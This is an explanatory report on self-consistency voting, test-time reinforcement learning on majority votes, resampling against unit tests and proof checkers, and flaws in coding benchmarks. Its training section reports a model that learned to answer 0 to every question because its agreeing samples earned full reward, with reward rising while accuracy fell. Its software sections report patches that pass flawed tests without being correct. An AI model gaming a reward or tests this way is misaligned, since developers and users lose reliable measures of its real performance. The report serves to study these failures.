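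| Model | Accuracy, fixed vote | Accuracy, early stopping | Samples, fixed vote | Samples, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.4% | 76.2% | 40 | 10.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 54.0% | 54.1% | 40 | 21.7 |
| code-davinci-002 | 69.7% | 69.8% | 104.1 | 49.4 |

The rule saved the least on Vicuna, the weakest of the three, probably because its answers were more scattered, so a clear leader took longer to emerge. On programming tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues compared programs by their outputs on test inputs instead of by their text. Early stopping cut the average number of programs from 312.5 to 173.6, and accuracy changed from 35.2% to 35.6%.

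The 95% threshold holds on average, rather than for every problem, if all splits between the two leading answers are equally common. It overstates the leading answer's reliability when the split is close. If a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45% of the time, 31% of the runs in which the first four samples match stop on the less likely answer. Some later rules give a stricter guarantee that holds however often the system checks the votes. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes one that certifies that an answer has more than half of the model's probability, and another that certifies that it is the single most likely answer.

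Other successors change the information the system uses. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews rules that stop when all recent answers agree, that add the model's token probabilities to the vote counts, or that share one sampling budget across many questions. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) has the model alternate between reasoning in writing and writing a program that computes the answer. Sampling can stop as soon as the two approaches agree, on the assumption that they are less likely to make the same mistake. The method also runs the Beta rule in case only one approach suits the problem.

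None of these rules guarantees that the answer is correct. On problem E in the first section, eight samples gave 5, two gave 3, and the right answer was 6. The Beta rule gives 5 a 96.7% chance of being ahead, so it would have stopped by the tenth sample. An oracle would have rejected all ten answers. A system with oracle stopping draws the most samples on problems it keeps getting wrong, whereas one that stops on agreement draws the most on problems where its answers are divided. Stopping on agreement can at best reproduce the result of the full vote with fewer samples.

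### Deciding which problems to vote on

Voting lowers accuracy on any problem where a wrong answer is the most common one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) counted how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions. The study drew 64 samples per question from two small models without special training in reasoning.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
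| One sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Vote over 64 samples | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Problems on which voting lowers accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |

Majority voting can lower accuracy on most problems and still raise the average if its gains on the rest are large enough. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right on six problems out of ten, where some wrong answer is more common, and a 60% chance on the other four. One sample scores 36% on average. A majority vote over many samples gets the first six wrong and the other four right. Accuracy falls by 20 points on each of the six and rises by 40 points on each of the four, so the average rises to 40%.

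Four-option questions make this imbalance possible. A right answer that isn't the most common one has at most half the probability, so voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 points. A right answer can be the most common with just over 25%, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. Bahuguna measured losses of up to 47 points and gains of up to 66 for Qwen, and losses of up to 46 and gains of up to 70 for Llama.

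The share of problems harmed is a poor measure of the size of the harm, since a fall from 2% to zero counts as much as a fall of 47 points. The average is still the relevant figure for someone who can't tell the two kinds of problem apart. But Qwen's average gain also depended on which problems were used. Bahuguna formed hypotheses on 47 of the questions and tested them on the other 151. On those 151, Qwen scored 31.8% both with one sample and with the vote, so its whole gain came from the first 47, which were easier for it.

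Accuracy could be much higher if a system voted only on the problems where voting helps. An oracle that chose the best number of samples for each problem, from 1 to 64, scored 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Those scores are partly inflated because the oracle made its choices using the same samples it was scored on. Bahuguna estimates the real room for improvement over one sample at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

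Bahuguna then tried to use agreement among samples to get some of this improvement. The rule was to draw eight samples, return the leading answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise take the full vote over 64 samples. For Qwen, this scored 36.8%, against 36.9% for the full vote, and used an average of 40.4 samples per problem. For Llama, it scored 31.2%, against 31.3%, and used an average of 45.6. None of the 22 settings Bahuguna tried was meaningfully more accurate than the full vote.

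This result is unsurprising because when six of eight samples agree, drawing another 56 will rarely change the most common answer, so the rule returns almost the same answers as the full vote. To do better, the rule would need a way to detect when the most common answer is wrong, and agreement doesn't show that on these questions.

| Share of samples that agree | Qwen, leading answer right | Llama, leading answer right |
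|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Qwen's answers were more likely to be correct when its samples agreed strongly, although almost half of the answers with the highest agreement were still wrong. High agreement did not predict correctness for Llama, whose accuracy on these questions is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The Llama figure for the highest agreement is based on only 35 problems.

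Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, studied the same decision for even smaller models, with at most about one billion parameters. They compared a model's answer at temperature zero with a vote over five samples, on GSM8K and MATH-500. Across eight combinations of model, numerical precision and test, voting changed 4% to 12.5% of the answers from wrong to right and 3% to 10.5% from right to wrong. It raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 percentage points in seven combinations. In the eighth, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-0.5B on MATH-500, it lowered accuracy from 12.5% to 9.5%.

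Between 80% and 90% of the spoiled answers came from votes in which the winner had at most two of the five samples. The researchers also built a rule that skipped the vote when the model's confidence in its first answer was high. The rule cut computation by 36% to 79% and kept about 98% of the accuracy of always voting. The 98% figure is uncertain, because the lower bounds of its intervals fall between 76% and 86%. As in Bahuguna's result, a usable signal saved computation but didn't add the accuracy that an answer key would have.

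### Reasoning makes wrong answers agree more often

Whether agreement is a good sign depends on how often a model's wrong answers coincide. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same problem are identical. If a problem has n wrong samples, and n_a of them gave the wrong answer a, the index is

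C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), with the sum running over the different wrong answers.

Problems B and C in the first section show how C rises when wrong samples agree with each other. On problem B, six samples were wrong. Three gave 40, two gave 20 and one gave 35, so C = (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 0) / (6 × 5) = 0.27. On problem C, seven samples were wrong. Six gave 9 and one gave 8, so C = (6 × 5 + 0) / (7 × 6) = 0.71. The vote picked the right answer on problem B but not on problem C.

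To separate the effect of reasoning from differences in size and training, Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 weights with and without a long chain of reasoning. The main result comes from two such pairs, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. Four other models, two that reason and two that don't, provided a wider comparison. Each of the eight model versions answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

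| Test | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| AIME | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| AMC | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

AMC is a school mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a test of broad knowledge with ten options per question. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. If reasoning had no effect, the chance of all ten going that way would be about one in a thousand. Several of the individual differences are uncertain, because the index can be computed only for problems with at least two wrong answers, and the models made few errors with reasoning on.

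Problem difficulty could also have explained this. A model that reasons solves the easier problems, so its remaining errors are on harder ones, where wrong answers might match more often anyway. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. One pair had too few such problems, and the other nine showed the same effect.

This should make voting less useful for reasoning models, and at first it seems to. On MATH-500, going from one sample to a vote over eight added 1.1 points on average for four reasoning models and 3.5 points for four models without reasoning. But the reasoning models had fewer mistakes left to correct. Althoubi therefore divided each gain by the headroom, meaning the share of problems that a single sample gets wrong. Both groups recovered 25% of it. The Qwen3 pairs show the same thing:

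| Model on MATH-500 | One sample | Vote over eight | Headroom recovered | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 94.8% | 96.4% | 31% | 5,251 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 32% | 1,200 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 95.8% | 97.0% | 29% | 4,376 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 30% | 878 |

Reasoning makes wrong samples more likely to share the same answer, which hurts the vote on problems where most samples are wrong, but it also makes such problems rarer. These two effects seem to cancel out. Over the ten comparisons, fewer than half of the samples were right on 13.6% of problems with reasoning on and 36.9% with it off. On the four tests other than MATH-500, voting recovered 16.3% of the headroom for the reasoning models and 9.1% for the others, so shared errors didn't make voting less useful overall.

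On this test, one answer from Qwen3-8B with reasoning was more accurate than a majority vote over eight answers without reasoning, and it used fewer tokens. The single answer scored 94.8% with 5,251 tokens, while the vote scored 89.4% with about 9,600.

Althoubi suggests that agreement failed as a signal in Bahuguna's study because errors coincided. That may well be right, but reasoning can't have made them coincide, since neither model in that study had a reasoning mode. Agreement was a useful signal for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where a randomly chosen right answer had higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time with reasoning off and 92% with it on. A system could use agreement there to decide which answers a person should check, even though agreement can't supply a better answer.

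### Weighting votes by confidence

A plain vote counts every sample equally. If a model were more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, giving confident samples more weight would let a correct answer win with a minority of the votes. The first paper on self-consistency found no benefit from weighting by the model's own probabilities. Althoubi tested a wider range of signals. Six methods each weighted the votes by one signal, such as the probability of the answer, the length of the reasoning or the number of hedging words, and a seventh combined all six.

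Seven methods, eight model versions and five tests make 280 comparisons with the plain vote. At the usual 5% level, about 14 would look significant by chance if weighting had no effect. Only five did, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

Weighting made little difference because it rarely changed the result. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote had only a slight advantage, being right 56.3% of the time. Eight samples per problem are too few to rule out a small benefit from weighting, or a larger one from methods that discard low-confidence samples.

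A confidence signal can predict which questions a model will get right without showing which of its answers to one question is right. Bahuguna tested this with the margin between the option a model chose and its next most likely option, measured when the model writes its answer letter. Across all questions, Qwen had a large margin in 82% of its right answers and 76% of its wrong ones. But when Bahuguna compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the difference disappeared. Samples that disagreed with the majority typically had margins just as large, with odds of hundreds of millions to one in favor of the option they chose. The reasoning before the letter seems to have already settled the answer, so the letter's probability mostly reflects the conclusion of that reasoning.

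When Althoubi fitted the combined method to Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer counted in its favor with reasoning off but against it with reasoning on. A weighting rule tuned in one mode could therefore make results worse in the other.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Agreement can also change the model itself. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on questions without answer keys, using its own majority answer as the label. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, repeated these steps:

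1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. Software takes the most common answer as the label.
3. Of the 64 answers, 32 go into training. Each gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the next round starts with the updated model.

Training on majority votes, separately for each test's questions, raised the single-sample accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Zuo and colleagues also trained the model on the true answers to the MATH-500 questions and tested it on those same questions. Training on votes came close to this result without using the true answers.

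Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% on those of medium difficulty, which suggests that something other than difficulty caused many failures. On the easiest problems, training raised its accuracy to 71.2% and cut its average response from 2,339 tokens to 624, under a limit of 3,072. Qwen models are also unusual, because earlier work found that they improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, rising from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

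It is less obvious why training works when the majority is wrong. Zuo and colleagues point out that a wrong label can still produce correct rewards. If the label is 24 and the truth is 18, a sample that answered 30 correctly gets a reward of 0. Early in training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The high reward accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reward of 0 is nearly always correct when nearly all answers are wrong. The few answers that get a reward of 1 may still be wrong.

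Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better explanation. Each training step combines many questions into one change to the model, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels matter only if they push the model in a common direction, and the errors of the majority vote mostly cancelled out. In one batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update made right answers more likely on 82% of them. Reversing 20% of the true rewards at random left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share according to a common pattern, the length of the response, changed it greatly.

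True labels still gave a better final model. After 20 steps, training on votes had raised single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, almost as much as the 26.2 points from true labels. But the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote rewards, compared with 84.5% with true labels. Training on votes therefore mainly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting.

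### Why training on votes can collapse

The reward favors the most common answer whether or not it is right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this does to a single problem. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best response to the reward in each round is

new p = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p),

where m is above 1 and depends on how far the training lets the model move in one round. This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by m every time. On problem C in the first section, the wrong answer 9 had 60% of the samples and the right answer 7 had 30%. With m = 2, three rounds raise the wrong answer to 92% and reduce the right one to about 6%. A real update moves only part of the way, but in the same direction. If the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 100%, and the model eventually stops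 producing the right answer at all.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this error from a second one, in which the most common answer among the samples is, by chance, not the model's most likely answer. More samples per question reduce the second error but not the first. The paper's method makes smaller changes when the vote is divided, so it also addresses only the second. Other refinements have had modest effects. Across 42 combinations of model and test, *CoRE* (2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 points for rewards based on the plain vote and 21.7 for a version that also uses confidence and the structure of the reasoning.

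Training on majority votes can fail if it continues too long. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with true labels. The model trained on votes did as well or better at first, but then its accuracy fell. Adjusting the settings delayed the decline, but even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar sharp fall for three Qwen models trained on MATH.

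The most extreme case comes from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). After 846 steps of training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B had learned to give 0 as its final answer regardless of the question. In one response it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then answered 0. Because all of its samples agreed, the same wrong answer earned the full reward on every question. Wilson and colleagues warn about this kind of shared error in their explanation.

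In a study by He and colleagues, small sets of questions were safer because training on them changed the model's behavior only locally. That fits the good results on AIME, which has just 30 questions a year. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when a model revisits the same questions until its errors build up, but their training runs were too short to test this.

A developer can't detect the collapse from the reward. In He and colleagues' experiments, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because more and more of the model's samples gave the same answer. To know when to stop training, the developer needs some problems with known answers, even if the training uses none.

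## What happens when a deployed system does have a checker?

A system with a reliable checker can turn coverage into accuracy by sampling until an answer passes. A proof assistant comes close to being such a checker. Unit tests are weaker because some wrong programs pass them, and drawing more samples does not make a passing program more likely to be correct. Many published results on software also depend on tests that a real user would not have.

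A task has a usable checker when a computer can test an answer without already knowing the right one. The SAT problems in the third section qualify because a computer can check an assignment just by substituting it into the formula. Formal proofs and programs with tests also qualify. Most word problems lack a usable checker because the only quick way to test a final number is to compare it with the answer key.

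### Proof assistants

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a program states a theorem in a formal language, a model writes a proof, and the software checks that every step follows. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classes proof checkers as oracles, although they need no answer key. A proof assistant can reject a valid proof, for instance if it runs out of time. The system then needs more samples, but the mistaken rejection never leads it to return an invalid proof.

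Brown and colleagues sampled 10,000 Lean proofs for each of 130 competition problems. With enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved more of the problems than the much stronger GPT-4o did with one attempt at each. A user could get the same result, because Lean would identify the valid proofs.

These problems are easier in one respect than the originals, because each formal statement includes the answer. One theorem gives the formula v = bh/3 with b = 30 and h = 6.5, and the model has to prove that v = 65. The original word problem asked for that number, so a system that started from it would have to find 65 itself and then translate the claim into Lean. If it mistranslated the problem, Lean could certify a true theorem that doesn't answer the question. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this translation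 as a significant remaining challenge.

Proof assistants are especially useful on open problems, where no answer key exists. GPT-6 Astra's score of 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, the set of open problems described earlier, amounts to about two solutions. Lean could confirm them no matter how many other attempts had failed.

Lean also reports where a proof fails, so a model can revise it. This loop works like oracle stopping, except that a deployed system can run it. It is still an open question whether a revision that uses the error message is more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt. Brown and colleagues gave their models only one turn per attempt, so their results don't answer it. They expected feedback to improve the proofs but noted that each attempt would then cost more.

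### The limit of resampling until a test passes

Unit tests check only the cases they contain. Stroebl and colleagues describe a HumanEval task that asks for the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests used only whole numbers.

Suppose a system keeps drawing programs until one passes. Let p be the chance that a program is right and f the chance that a wrong program passes, and assume for now that every right program passes. Each attempt then has three possible results:

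- The program is right and passes, with probability p.
- The program is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The program is wrong and fails, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f), and the system tries again.

Every attempt starts afresh, so earlier failures don't affect whether the program that finally passes is right. The probability that it is right is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. With f = 0.05, a test suite that catches 95% of wrong programs, the results are:

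| Single-sample accuracy, p | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that the accepted program is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 95% |
| 20% | 4.2 | 83% |
| 5% | 10.3 | 51% |
| 1% | 16.8 | 17% |

In the last row, 500 samples would include a correct program more than 99% of the time, but wrong programs that pass the tests outnumber correct ones by about five to one. For the accepted program to be correct 90% of the time, the tests would have to let through only about one wrong program in 900.

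Tests that reject some correct programs further lower the chance that an accepted program is correct. If the tests accept a correct program with probability c, that chance becomes pc / (pc + (1 − p)f). At p = 0.2 and f = 0.05, rejecting half of the correct programs lowers it from 83% to 71%. With a proof assistant, f is zero, so rejecting correct proofs doesn't lower the chance and only means that the system has to sample for longer.

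### Weaker models and the cost of wrong code

Stroebl and colleagues measured the limit on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the checker. When a program passed, they ran it on the larger test set from HumanEval+ or MBPP+ and treated that result as the truth. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

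The lower a model's single-sample accuracy, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Some models' passing programs were correct less often than a single program from GPT-4o, so those models can't match GPT-4o by resampling against these tests, no matter how many samples are drawn.

Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and therefore write more fragile programs. That may be true, but the formula predicts much of the pattern without it. Even if every model's wrong programs were equally likely to pass, a weaker model would have a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed, because it writes fewer correct ones.

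The quality of the tests matters too. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the tests were correct, and the link with model strength was clearer on these tasks. The larger, extended test sets also had faults. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly because of a bug in how the extended tests compared large numbers.

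Resampling looks less attractive when wrong code is penalized. Stroebl and colleagues gave a system 1 point for a right program, 0 if no program passed the checker, and a penalty for a wrong program that passed. They ignored the cost of computing. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Code Llama. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts.

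Extra attempts become riskier because the easy tasks leave the loop first. A simple model in the same paper shows how. It uses values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, where 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. For 100 tasks, these values give:

| Attempts allowed | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Nothing accepted | Net points, penalty of 1 | Net points, penalty of 4 |
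|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 33.1 | 44.9 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 17.2 | 18.4 | 47.2 | −4.3 |
| 3 | 67.2 | 21.1 | 11.7 | 46.1 | −17.1 |
| No limit | 71.6 | 28.4 | 0 | 43.2 | −41.9 |

On the first attempt, about five right programs pass for every wrong one. By the third attempt, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and more of the newly accepted programs are wrong than right. A second attempt is worth making if the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit from a right one, but not if the harm is four times the benefit.

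The best limit on attempts varied considerably between models. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs grew more slowly with extra attempts, so the best limit was much higher when the penalty for a bug was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their finding that the best limit is often below ten depends on the model and on the harm a bug would do, which is much greater in security software than in a throwaway script.

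### The tests behind a software score

Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from open-source projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43%.

The 56% is coverage, the share of issues for which at least one of the 250 patches passed tests hidden from the model. The same tests selected the patch and scored it. According to *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a patch must pass tests that reveal the reported problem without breaking the project's existing tests. A developer who wants an issue fixed has the existing tests but usually lacks the ones that reveal the problem, since programmers often write those along with the fix. A deployed system could therefore generate the same 250 patches and still have no reliable way to choose which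 one to submit.

The same assumption affects Brown and colleagues' cost comparison. Five attempts by DeepSeek's model resolved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt by GPT-4o resolved 24.0% for $39, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 26.7% for $51. DeepSeek's model was cheaper per attempt, but only its score benefited from using the hidden tests to choose among patches. A fair comparison would require each system to choose its own patch without those tests.

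A system can write the missing tests itself. Stroebl and colleagues warn that generated tests may reject correct programs and accept wrong ones, and they leave the effect of such tests an open question. The resampling formula still applies, but p, c and f would all depend on the model. A model that misunderstood the issue could write both a wrong patch and a test that the patch passes.

Even tests written by people can give inconsistent results. Brown and colleagues found that 34 of the 300 issues (11.3%) had flaky tests, which could pass a patch on one run and fail the same patch on the next. For 30 of them, even the benchmark's own correct solution got inconsistent results. Some of the model's patches relied on the order of items in a Python set, which Python doesn't guarantee, so they passed only when the items happened to be in the right order.

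Sampling more patches makes it more likely that a bad one will pass a flaky test suite by chance. If a flaky suite passes a bad patch 10% of the time, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of 20 such patches will pass. Brown and colleagues reduced this risk by running flaky suites 11 times and taking a majority vote of the verdicts. If the runs are independent, a patch that passes 10% of the time would pass that vote only about 0.03% of the time. The overall trend was similar when they left out all 34 issues with flaky suites.

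Other test suites reject correct solutions. CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, includes solutions known to be correct. Of the 122 test problems with solutions in the right version of Python, 35 had at least one supplied solution that failed the tests. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use invalid inputs, such as zero where the problem promises a positive number. On these problems, a model must solve the task and also happen to produce the output the tests expect, so part of the gain from repeated sampling may come from matching faulty tests.

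Newer benchmarks have similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken. Some tests check for details that the prompt never mentions, so they reject working code. Others cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. Reviewing agents identified weak coverage as the main problem in 4.1% of tasks, and it was the label human engineers chose most often for 9.4% of tasks.

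The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of requests the model properly fulfilled. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

### Passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer

Software maintainers judge patches by a stricter standard than whether they pass a test suite. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reports an experiment in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

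Maintainers can be inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points above their adjusted approval rates and 35 points above their raw ones.

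Maintainers rejected some patches because they broke other code or failed to fix the issue, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. A patch with poor style may still work. The study therefore shows that tests are an incomplete measure of usable code, but its headline figure overestimates how often tests accept code that doesn't work.

The models also had no chance to respond to the reviews, as a human programmer normally would. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The tests rarely rejected valid patches on these projects. When METR asked maintainers about patches that had failed the tests, it found valid ones for only one of 27 issues.

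An earlier, smaller study, *METR Research Update*, found the same kind of difference on 18 tasks from two large projects. Agents often wrote code that worked but that developers could not easily use as it was, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low overall quality. The tasks were much larger, with human solutions averaging more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. Models have improved since both studies, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

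Benchmark developers can narrow the gap by adding tests where existing ones are weak. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) proposes a tool, PatchDiff, that generates tests to expose differences in how patches behave. A person then decides whether a difference reveals a mistake. Adding the tests that reveal mistakes to the benchmark would catch similar mistakes in later patches and so reduce f, which resampling alone can't do.

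### Public tests, private tests and votes among programs

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) compared checkers of different strengths on the same programming problems. The researchers chose 28 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, each of which Qwen3-8B solved in between 0.2% and 69% of 512 attempts. Each problem had on average about three public tests, like the examples a contestant sees, and 37.5 private ones. The researchers also built weak checkers that rejected about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs.

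A weak checker improves accuracy only slightly. For a model that is right 20% of the time, the formula gives an accuracy among accepted programs of 25% if the checker rejects a quarter of wrong programs, 33% if it rejects half, and 50% if it rejects three-quarters. The number of tests is a poor guide to a checker's strength, because a few well-chosen tests can catch more mistakes than many redundant ones. The checkers that rejected 75% of wrong programs used an average of only 1.5 tests per problem.

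Yoshiyama and colleagues found that drawing more samples helped mainly when the checker was strong. A strong checker often rejects every program in a small batch, so drawing more gives it a better chance of finding a correct one. A weak checker soon accepts something, and further samples are of the same mixed quality. The strongest checker in the study combined the public and private tests, which also determined the final score, so its results measure coverage, as on SWE-bench Lite. The public tests alone are closer to what a user would have.

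A system can also compare the programs that pass. Functional majority voting runs each one on a set of inputs and picks the program whose outputs most often match those of the others. It needs no correct outputs, so it can use inputs that a pass-or-fail test cannot. The resampling limit assumes that a system returns the first program that passes, so voting can beat the limit if the right programs behave alike and the wrong ones fail in different ways.

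Functional voting worked best when the correct behavior was the most common one among Qwen3-8B's programs, which happened on only 10 of the 28 problems. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the correct behavior was second most common, and it could not find the solution when that behavior ranked third or lower. On one problem the correct behavior ranked 37th, so a vote would almost certainly miss it, though strong tests could still find a correct program.

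The paper's own method trains the model without checking answers to the target problems. One copy of the model invents simpler, related problems and writes a program that solves each one. Running each program produces the correct outputs for that problem's tests, and a second copy learns by trying to pass them. This training raised the average share of correct programs by 35 percentage points, and the method was the best on average at every checker strength.

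Training takes a lot of compute. The solver makes 384 attempts at practice problems in each step, or 19,200 over the full 50 steps for a single target problem, although most of the improvement came in the first ten steps. Training also made almost no difference on the nine problems that Qwen3-8B solved at most 10% of the time. With the strongest checkers, ordinary resampling did slightly better than training on those problems, because it could still pick out the rare correct program.

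### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

An oracle in mathematics never accepts a wrong final answer, but it can accept a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. If a user needs the derivation as well as the number, that is also a false positive.

Wang and colleagues had people check the reasoning in solutions from general Llama models and math-specialized Qwen models. For one problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The sum is about 3.847, but the model calculated 3.318. The whole-number part of both is 3, so the solution was marked correct against the answer key. For another, from the AIME, Llama-3.1-70B described seven steps without carrying out any calculations, then gave the right answer, 245. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is unlikely, and the model may have reproduced the answer from its training data.

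Wang and colleagues scored accuracy in two ways, by checking only the answer and by also checking the reasoning. Both scores rose with more samples, but the gap between them remained. Faulty reasoning was more common on harder problems. On AIME, it was also more common in the general models than in the specialized ones, even when the general model was much larger.

Right answers reached by faulty reasoning inflated coverage more than the accuracy of answers selected by a reward model, because coverage counts a problem as solved if even one sample has the right answer. When Wang and colleagues counted only sound solutions, the gap between the two measures shrank. Part of the selection gap on hard mathematics problems therefore comes from problems where every sample with the right answer had faulty reasoning, so no selection method could have found a valid solution.

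Brown and colleagues' check of 105 GSM8K solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, described earlier, suggests that the problem is small on easier questions, since only six solutions had flawed reasoning. The wrong answer-key entry they found was for a question about bets on three horse races. The bettor loses $5, wins $11 and then loses one and a half times the amount won. The key puts the last loss at $15 instead of $16.50, so its average loss per race is $3 instead of $3.50.

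The flawed solutions were more common on problems the model solved less often. None of the 30 solutions from problems it solved at least 75% of the time were flawed, compared with three of the 30 from problems it solved 10% to 25% of the time. These are small samples of grade-school problems, so they are weak evidence about how often a model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning on an olympiad question.

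Another model can't yet reliably find these errors. Wang and colleagues built a test from 453 solutions that people had checked, and neither the open models nor GPT-4o identified the faulty ones well. They did not test later reasoning models, which may do better.

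## How much of the gap can a learned judge recover?

A learned judge can recover most of the selection gap if it is much stronger than the model that wrote the answers. One 2026 study found that such a judge recovered 71% to 93% of the gap on three mathematics tests. But a stronger judge could often have solved the problems itself, so the comparison should include its own answers. Models that judge their own answers have mostly done no better than a majority vote.

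### How judges score and choose

The simplest judge is a reward model that takes a problem and a finished solution and returns one number, such as the probability that the answer is right. Developers train it on solutions already marked right or wrong, so it needs an answer key only during training. A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, scores each step of the reasoning. To rank whole solutions, the system has to combine the step scores, for example by taking the lowest one.

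A language model can also write out its check of a solution before it gives a verdict. It can redo a calculation or point to a condition that the solution ignored, but this takes much longer. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) report that a judge that writes out its checks took about 130 seconds to choose among 16 solutions, while their small judge took 0.006 seconds.

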